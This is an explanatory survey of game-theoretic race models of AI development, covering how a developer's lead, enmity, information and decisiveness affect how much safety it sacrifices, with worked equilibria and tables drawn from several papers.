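# Race models linking a frontier AI lab's lead to its safety investment

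## The question and the concepts the models share

Race models of AI development use game theory to describe two or more developers competing to build the most capable AI. Each developer chooses how much speed or money to give up to lower the chance of a disaster. Researchers have published such models since at least 2013, and several new ones appeared in 2026. Much in these models depends on the lead, or gap, which is how far the most capable developer is ahead of the next one, in capability or in months.

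A lead could make a lab more cautious or less. A lab that is six months ahead could spend five months on testing and still finish first. In one plan from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on reducing misalignment risk, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. But a lead is also valuable, and a developer may take risks to keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe how each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

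### Three positions in a race

The question is whether an AI developer with a large lead cuts fewer corners on safety. It might, because safety work takes time and this developer has time to spare. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that the larger the gap to second place, the less reason a front-runner has to trade safety for speed. But a leader may not know how large its lead is, because rivals keep their newest models in-house. Competition can also encourage safety, since customers who dislike an unsafe product can go elsewhere. Askell and colleagues note that a company able to shut out all later competitors would probably face less market pressure to be safe, though still some.

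One question is whether developers cut safety most when they are neck and neck, meaning equal or nearly equal in capability. When two developers are level, a small cut to safety can decide who wins, so cutting is tempting. It is less tempting if the other side can see the cut and match it, because then both run more risk and neither gets ahead. Fudenberg and Koh point out that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain each other. Innovation economists describe a related escape-competition effect, in which evenly matched firms innovate harder when competition is stronger, because a lead lets them escape it. This effect concerns research effort, though, and a firm can work harder without working less safely.

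A laggard, meaning a developer behind the leader, may gamble if it is close enough that a risk might win the race, since losing by a wide margin is no worse than losing by a narrow one. If it is too far back, it may reduce its effort because catching up is unlikely or the reward would be too small, which economists call the discouragement effect. A laggard may also be content where it is. Askell and colleagues list the advantages of arriving late, including free-riding on the front-runner's research and having a better view of the market.

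### The parts of a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a single number, called capability, for how good each team is at building AI. The lead is the difference between the two highest numbers. The same lead can represent different amounts of time, depending on how fast capability is growing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures capability on an index from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed needs about fifteen months to cover the first half of the index but only about three to cover the second, because AI speeds up the research.

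Developers race for a prize, which in the simplest models is a single reward for whoever finishes first. An essay published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, objects that AI competition has no finish line, that AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, and that AI products show few of the network effects that keep a first mover ahead. The objection is most damaging to models with one winner-takes-all prize. Fudenberg and Koh avoid part of it because the two firms in their model earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. But each firm still keeps everything it learns, so the objection about leaks also applies to their model.

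Most of the models also assume a safety-performance trade-off, meaning that more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, a team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

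This trade-off does not hold for every product. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) vary its strength with a parameter for how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. They call this added difficulty a safety tax. It can be small or absent, as with self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that was capable but unsafe. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also benefit from getting to market quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for their own failures. They think AI companies have the same incentives, but in weaker form.

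How much a small sacrifice of safety buys depends on decisiveness, or how surely a small advantage in performance decides who wins. In *Racing to the Precipice* the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. If *d* is one state's performance minus its rival's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*)),

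where *m* is the decisiveness. Take a performance lead of 0.1. With *m* at 1 it gives a 52 percent chance of winning, barely better than a coin toss. With *m* at 10 the chance is 73 percent, and with *m* at 50 it is above 99 percent.

Both models give a developer's own safe victory a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity, which measures how much worse the developer considers that outcome than winning safely itself. A developer with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

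The disaster may be a shared risk, which harms every competitor, or a private risk, which harms only the developer that caused it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a game in which unsafe choices raised only the player's own chance of a setback. A developer has every reason to weigh the damage from a private risk, but has reason to weigh only part of the damage from a shared risk because the rest falls on others. Gan calls this the hazard externality: each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

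Models that run over time express danger as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.12. The probability of disaster in that year is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the disaster has not already happened. Gan also separates the danger of having an AI model of a given capability in use from the danger of training a stronger one. The first builds up every month, while the second comes with each gain in capability, so a pause stops only the second.

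### Why both firms may skimp

The models predict behaviour by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. The competitors may not like the result.

Suppose two evenly matched firms each choose once between being careful and skimping. A careful winner avoids disaster 90 percent of the time, and a skimping winner 60 percent. If both firms make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one skimps, it wins 90 percent of the time. Each firm values its own safe victory at 100 and every other outcome at zero, so enmity is 1. Each cell gives firm A's expected payoff, then firm B's.

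| | B is careful | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 45, 45 | 9, 54 |
| **A skimps** | 54, 9 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 54 by skimping and 45 by being careful. If B skimps, A gets 30 by skimping and 9 by being careful. So A skimps whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both skimping is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each firm with 30 when both could have had 45 by being careful. This happens even though neither firm is reckless by temperament or mistaken about the danger.

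If enmity falls to 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 50. A firm facing a careful rival then does better by being careful too, getting 67.5 rather than 58.5. But if the rival skimps, the firm still does better by skimping, getting 45 rather than 36. Mutual care and mutual skimping are now both equilibria. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice only if a firm thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. The choice therefore depends on trust, which Askell and colleagues put first among five factors that help companies cooperate.

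They also acknowledge that such tables are crude. Real companies choose how much care to take, may skimp on it without meaning to, and cannot always tell what a rival is doing. These companies also interact repeatedly, so one that skimps now can expect its rivals to respond later.

### Three meanings of safety investment

Safety investment, in the broad sense, is the speed, resources or early release that a developer gives up to lower the chance of a disaster. Individual models define it more narrowly, and readers can miss the difference when they see the word "safety".

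In some models, safety investment is a share of resources. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), a firm splits its scarce resources between safety and speed in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Gan's baseline, a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

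For Fudenberg and Koh, safety investment means giving up speed. Firms in their model have no safety budget. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances on its own at a fixed rate, and danger begins when the most capable firm passes it. Firms choose only their speed at each moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Pacing falls between the two and means advancing capability no faster than safety knowledge advances. Amodei (2026) used the word in a similar sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, when several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace that September. Moving resources is different from losing speed, even when one causes the other. In Gan's scenario, a lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens an eighteen-month climb only to about twenty-two months, because its stock of chips keeps growing.

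Safety can also mean waiting to deploy a capability the developer may already have. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks.

How much safety a lead allows depends on which of these meanings is used. Waiting shortens a lead month for month, so a developer three months ahead can hold back a finished system for three months before a rival catches up. A larger safety budget may shorten the lead very little if the money comes out of customer service, or a lot if it comes out of research. A lab could also raise its safety budget every year while training new models as fast as its chips allow. This would count as more safety in Jensen and colleagues' model but as none in Fudenberg and Koh's.

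### One developer's safety and the total risk

The risk everyone faces depends on a developer's own safety level, on who wins, and on whether the losers can also cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues give two versions of the total risk. In one, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the total risk is the average of the developers' individual risks, each weighted by that developer's chance of winning. In the other, every developer can cause one independently, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the developers' individual chances of not causing one. The example of two firms in the table shows how much the total risk can differ between the two versions.

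| | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Either firm can cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10% | 19% |
| One careful, one skimps | 37% | 46% |
| Both skimp | 40% | 64% |

In the middle row, when only the winner can cause the disaster, one firm's care lowers the total risk by just three percentage points, from 40 to 37 percent, because the careful firm will probably lose. When either firm can cause the disaster, the same care lowers the risk by eighteen points.

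Under Fudenberg and Koh's rule, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a laggard racing at full speed adds no danger until it catches up. A finding that leaders are cautious would be reassuring under that rule, but much less so if any laggard could cause the disaster by itself.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, or that an intuitive conclusion does not, but it cannot show that the assumptions describe real labs. Two models can reach opposite conclusions about leaders without either containing an error, if only one has a finish line. Adding numbers to a model does not remove this limitation. Gan's numbers come partly from other people's judgments and partly from assumption, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or the real risk.

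In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han kept the rules of competition fixed and varied only the maximum private risk, at 10, 60 or 90 percent, so a difference between those groups could have been attributed to the risk level. But because a player's position in the race depends on earlier choices, a link between falling behind and taking risks is harder to interpret as cause and effect. The players were also individuals in pairs, without anything like a company's board, investors or regulators, and the risk they faced was private, whereas the risk in the AI models is mostly shared. The two researchers describe direct evidence on technological races as limited.

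Other industries and competitions offer real stakes and long records, sometimes with good measures of who was ahead and by how much. They can show how people and firms in different positions respond to pressure, but the results are hard to apply to AI labs. If drug companies behave well in a close race, the reason may be the regulators and courts that Askell and colleagues describe. A failed drug can also do only limited harm to a rival company.

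The conduct of AI labs is direct evidence, but there is little of it. There are few frontier developers, and nobody can rerun their history with a wider gap between them. Outsiders see only released models, while the lead that matters may be between models still in-house. Fudenberg and Koh treat the lag between development and release as a strategic problem in its own right. Outsiders can also observe announcements more easily than budgets. When a lab delays a release, the cause may be caution, a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

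## One-shot contests: how a lead translates into safety

Much of the later work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice*. In its model, each team chooses a safety level once, and then the race is over. A lead makes the leader safer only if the teams know how large the lead is. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level depends on that capability instead. If the teams know no team's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level.

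### The 2013 model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and a safety level *s*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level alone determines the risk: its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner's expected payoff is therefore *s*, and each loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

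The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping every precaution. If μ is 10, two teams usually differ in capability by more than one point, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team with full precautions, whatever their capabilities.

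Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under three information conditions. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

### When everyone can see the lead

Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To win, the second team has to make up the difference by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. Its safest way to win is therefore a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to undercut the leader when

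*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without the second team undercutting it and winning. With less safety, it would take an unnecessary risk. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety at enmity 1 | Leader's safety at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0% | 0% |
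| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A tie leads to certain disaster. If two tied teams both chose a safety level of 50 percent, either could win outright by going down to 49. The other would then go to 48, and neither would have a reason to stop before zero. A lead equal to the enmity is enough for full safety.

This table expresses a lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. Suppose full precautions would delay a project by twelve months compared with taking none. A developer that is three months ahead then has a lead of 0.25. At enmity 1, it spends those three months on safety and gets a quarter of the way to full precautions. At enmity 0.5, it can spend six months, twice its lead, because its rival would rather let it win than take the risk of overtaking it.

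Enmity matters as much as the lead in this formula, and it may be easier to change. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to donate part of its winnings if its profits are enormous. Suppose the firms pledge half, and each firm considers a rival's donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Losing is then less bad compared with winning, so an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.25 then raises its safety from 25 to 40 percent. Bova and colleagues find that when no clear leader has emerged, a clause can often guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. However, the firms have to believe that the winner will pay, and a company with that much money might be able to obstruct the courts.

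### When teams cannot see each other

With no information, the teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win is worth *es*. The cost is the added danger in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

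*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With private information, a team can adjust its safety to its own capability *x*. Take two teams. In equilibrium the more capable one always wins, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/μ. Suppose safety rises by *k* for each unit of capability, so that *s* = *kx*. A rival's score then rises by only 1 − *k* for each unit of its capability. If a team lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable, and its chance of winning rises by ε/(μ(1 − *k*)). Each extra win is again worth *es*, and the added danger costs ε*x*/μ. Setting these equal gives

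*es* = (1 − *k*)*x*.

Substituting *kx* for *s* gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*), so the team's safety is *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. With *n* teams it is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Stronger teams therefore take fewer risks, whatever the actual gap between them and their rivals.

When two teams have enmity 1 and μ = 2, μ/(*en*) equals 1. With no information, both teams therefore take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

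With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk is 1/3.

With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1. The lead is at least 1 in a quarter of races, and those are perfectly safe. In the rest, small leads are more common than large ones. Weighting the risk 1 − Δ by the probability density of each lead, (2 − Δ)/2, gives

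∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12.

### The information hazard

In this example, the risk rises from 0 to 33 to 42 percent as the teams learn more. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. They had not expected it, since knowing more about a rival might seem to prevent needless panic.

Letting teams see each other's capabilities can raise or lower safety. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2. With private information, the leader's safety is 60 percent because it doesn't know whether the rival is close behind. With public information, it sees a lead of 1 and takes full precautions. But if both teams have a capability of 1.8, private information leaves each of them 90 percent safe, since each assumes it is probably ahead. Once they learn that they are level, their safety falls to zero. Whether openness helps on balance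 depends on how often the teams are close and how much they mind losing.

| Teams, enmity, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These risks come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The no-information column is the safest throughout, but the order of the other two can change. Halving both the enmity and μ leaves the public risk at 42 percent, because that risk depends only on the ratio of the lead to the enmity. The private risk rises to 56 percent, which makes public information safer than private information.

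The third row shows the reverse. When capability matters a great deal, public information is dangerous more often than private information, because it is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, while private information is dangerous only in the rare case that both teams are weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that ignorance of one's own capability was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it a lower limit on what real competitors know. Policy therefore cannot realistically aim for the zeros in the table, and the practical choice is between private and public information.

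*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lets a lab choose what to reveal, which no one does in the 2013 model. A lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which lets others patch the vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a warning is also evidence that the lab is ahead, and a rival may speed up in response. Labs with an advanced lead have more to lose from this and stay silent more often. Paying labs to report produces more warnings, but over a wide range it also raises the chance that each warning makes the rival speed up. Even so, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, because the lab would not otherwise accept the risk of a rival speeding up.

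### More teams

With public information, adding teams always raises the risk, because it brings the second team closer to the leader. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. With no information, adding teams also raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to make a victory safe.

Under private information, more teams make the race more dangerous when μ is low, as in the table, but can make it safer when μ is high. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

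Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. The teams in their model do not choose how much to invest, but later models that examine the number of firms include that choice.

### Adding luck

A tie is so destructive in the 2013 model because a team even slightly ahead is certain to win, and everyone knows this in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same payoffs for two states but add luck through a decisiveness parameter, *m*. The 2013 model is the special case in which *m* is infinite.

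The equilibrium now comes from two conditions. Let *s*₁ be the leader's safety, *s*₂ the laggard's and *p* the leader's chance of winning. With the logistic formula, a small cut of ε in either side's safety raises its chance of winning by *m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × ε. Each side cuts until the gain equals the added danger in the races it would have won anyway:

Leader: *m*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − (1 − *e*)*s*₂) = 1

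Laggard: *mp*(*s*₂ − (1 − *e*)*s*₁) = 1

As *m* grows, the rest of each left-hand side has to shrink towards zero. The leader wins at least half the time, so in the laggard's condition the bracket has to shrink, and *s*₂ approaches (1 − *e*)*s*₁. In the leader's condition the bracket stays positive, so 1 − *p* has to shrink, and the leader becomes almost certain to win. The leader needs only a tiny margin to win and turns any spare margin into safety, so the difference in safety, *s*₁ − *s*₂, approaches the lead Δ. Combining these results gives *s*₁ = Δ/*e*, the same as in the 2013 model. Once the lead exceeds *e*, the leader's safety stays at 1 and the laggard's at 1 − *e*.

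With a finite *m*, a tie no longer means zero safety. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, and both conditions reduce to *s* = 2/(*me*). At enmity 0.9, *s* is 22 percent when *m* is 10 and 44 percent when *m* is 5, and tied rivals take full precautions when *m* is below about 2.2. The next table compares the solutions for *m* = 10 with those for a perfectly decisive race, both at enmity 0.9.

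| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety, no luck | Laggard's safety, no luck | Leader's safety, *m* = 10 | Laggard's safety, *m* = 10 | Leader's chance of winning, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 3% | 38% | 18% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 7% | 62% | 18% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% | 89% |

The laggard is always less safe than the leader, but it does not become steadily more reckless as it falls behind. Without luck, its safety rises with the gap. At *m* = 10, its safety drops a little when a gap first opens and then stays at about 20 percent. A laggard with a slim chance of winning gains little by cutting safety further, and doing so would make a lucky win more dangerous. At enmity 1 the drop is larger, from 20 percent at a tie towards 10 percent far behind. Laggards do gamble in other models, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* whether they do depends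 on how hostile and how capable they are.

The amount of luck in the race also affects whether openness is dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness *m* is above 6, and safer below that. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft of the same work, reports that at *m* = 4 the winner's average safety is 64 percent with private information and 69 percent with public information. At *m* = 7 it is 55 percent with private information and 53 percent with public information, so the hazard from openness is small there. At infinite decisiveness, the 2013 formulas put both risks at about 49 percent.

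Lower decisiveness raises the risk because the less careful laggard wins more often, but it also lowers the risk because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by less. With public information, the danger comes mostly from states that know they are level. A small cut in safety helps their chances the most, so they respond strongly when that benefit shrinks. With private information, a weak state does not know whether its rival is close or far ahead, and it keeps taking risks as decisiveness falls further.

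Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery and colleagues suggest that it is high if developers can reach transformative AI just by scaling up known methods, because the developer with the most computing power can then be fairly sure of winning. They suggest it is low if nobody knows which algorithms will work. In 2022 they already saw large and relatively predictable gains from scale, which by their reasoning would favour keeping capabilities private.

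In a post about the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI labs published their capability results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the 2013 predictions. They attribute this to uncertainty about how research will turn out, but low enmity between the labs or customer demand for safe products would have the same effect.

### When the loser's system is also dangerous

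Both versions so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues call this assumption extreme, since a losing developer's AI could also do a lot of harm. They replace the winner's safety with a weighted average of both sides' safety, where the winner's weight, γ, is 1 in the basic model and 0.5 when both sides matter equally. They expect γ to be close to 1 if one developer suddenly finds the decisive algorithm and others can copy a safe version, and lower if capabilities rise gradually and the laggards also have powerful systems by the end.

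With no information and no luck, each side's safety becomes

*s* = μ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*))/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

In the earlier example of two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 2, this equals γ. When only the winner's safety matters, both teams are fully safe. When both teams' safety matters equally, safety falls to 50 percent and the risk of disaster rises from zero to one half. A team with enmity 1 gets nothing if its rival wins, so it has no reason to make the rival's victory safer. As γ falls, more of the benefit of its precautions goes to the rival, so it takes fewer.

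The risk is also higher because losers tend to be weaker, and weak competitors invest less in safety. But if enmity is below 1, a weak competitor also has a reason to be careful, because its safety now matters even when it loses. Under private information, this can make moderately strong competitors the most dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, the risk rises with the loser's weight in all three information conditions.

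### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with four cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private capabilities.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South African nuclear programme (low risk) | Missile race (high risk) |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race (high risk) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

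In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a state taking risks because it thought it was weak. But the United States was wrong about its rival, whereas states in the model have accurate beliefs about how capabilities are distributed. Building a thousand missiles is also different from skimping on the safety of a new technology.

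Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of a close race in which the rivals know where they stand. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme, but he changed course after the Soviet launch in October 1957. The United States failed in a launch attempt that December and put up its first satellite four months after Sputnik. This fits the prediction that a state hurries when it learns of a close rival. A failed satellite launch is not a disaster that affects every country, though, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race probably carried less risk overall.

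South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. No rival raced to respond, which Emery-Xu and colleagues credit to the secrecy. They count the gap as small, which is hard to justify because both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s. In the last case, countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but did not, because everyone could see how far behind they were. The gap may not have been the main reason, since the treaty also offered them peaceful nuclear technology and they would have risked retaliation by building weapons.

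The atomic bomb is the example for decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It increased spending enormously, and in 1945 it went ahead with the Trinity test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Decisiveness had probably risen, but so had enmity, because the United States had entered the war.

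The four cases show what the model's conditions might look like in practice, but they are weak evidence that the model is right, because each combination has only one case and the kind of risk differs from case to case.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own. Several results above depend on features that real races may lack.

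One simplifying assumption is that each team moves only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. But with a single move, teams cannot respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), firms can see when a rival stops, and this mostly helps them stop too. As Gan notes, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Openness can therefore be harmful in a single contest between close rivals and useful in a longer one. A single move also fixes the safety level for the whole race, so a developer cannot start fast and become more careful as the danger gets closer.

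The models also fix each developer's capability by chance, so nobody can work harder to gain a lead or close a gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption for states, arguing that races between them are usually too short for military budgets to grow much. The defence is weaker for AI companies, which keep adding computing power while they compete. The models cover only how a developer behaves once it has a lead. If a large lead is valuable, rivals may compete harder to gain it, and the models omit any safety they give up in doing so.

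Both models also assume that being safer always sets a team back in the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But the size of the setback can vary. If each unit of safety lowers the score by *k* points instead of one, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by Δ/*k* to overtake it, and the same derivation as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). Halving *k* therefore doubles the leader's safety level for a given lead. In a race without luck, level rivals still end up at zero safety for any *k* above zero, and become careful only if *k* is zero.

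Finally, the worst outcome in these models is worth zero, so at enmity 1 a disaster is no worse than losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption in a one-shot contest between two states. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the value of the prize.

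Suppose a disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, the winner takes everything and the decisiveness is 10. If the two states are level, pausing together and racing together are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it pauses whatever the other does, and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give the laggard a 38 percent chance of winning, so the total risk of disaster is about 6 percent. That is lower than the 15 percent that level states face if they race, but higher than the zero they would face if they trusted each other enough to pause.

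## How hard evenly matched developers race

In the one-shot contests, chance decides how capable each developer is, and a tie is one case among many. Other models isolate the evenly matched case by making developers identical from the start, and they let developers choose how fast to go or when to release a system. Modelers usually compare what identical firms choose separately with what they would choose together. Firms mostly go faster when they choose separately, for two reasons. A firm that speeds up takes some of the prize from its rivals, which benefits that firm but not the group. It may also endanger its rivals, and it has no reason to count the harm to them.

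### Dividing resources among more firms

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the shared risk of a catastrophe, which they call doom.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to cause doom when it arrives. In their model, five firms with 20 units each spend more of the total on speed than two firms with 50 each, partly because a firm's own precautions matter only if it builds AGI first, which happens less often with four rivals than with one. Adding teams usually raised the risk in the 2013 precipice model too, though not always when each team knew only its own capability.

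With enough firms, the race continues even though the expected payoff from building AGI has become negative. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the first AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 40 − 60 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it, a firm that stays out expects −60. If it joins, wins half the time and leaves the risk unchanged, it expects 20 − 60 = −40. Both firms therefore race and expect to lose 40 each, although each would get zero if both stayed out.

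In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda argues that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule that binds all firms would free them from having to keep up.

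Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the critical market size as the number of firms at which AGI stops being worth building. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With fewer firms than the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because a victory is worth protecting and a firm with more resources can invest in safety without giving up as much speed. With more firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. The firms are then racing mainly because their rivals are, so they have more reason to spend the extra resources on winning.

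A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but raise it in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Whether the AI industry is above or below the critical size depends on how dangerous and how valuable AGI would be, and people disagree widely about both.

### How much the contest adds

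Gan separates and quantifies the two reasons for going too fast. In the model, three identical labs each choose a fixed share of computing power to spend on capability research during takeoff, the climb from 0 to 1 on Gan's capability index. Each lab spends 5 percent on safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three such businesses. Each lab has a one in three chance of the prize when all three are level, rising to 55 percent for a lab that arrives a year before two level rivals.

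A lab accepts another month of delay if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard and calls the smallest reduction that a lab will accept its hurdle. If one rule sets the research share for every lab, delay costs them only the wait for their profits, so the hurdle is the discount rate *r*, which is 0.25 percent a month. For labs that choose separately, the hurdle is

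*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The hazard externality makes the first term three times the discount rate, because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term is the contest, meaning the chance of winning that a lab gives up to its rivals by arriving later. With κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent. Together they come to about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

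| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
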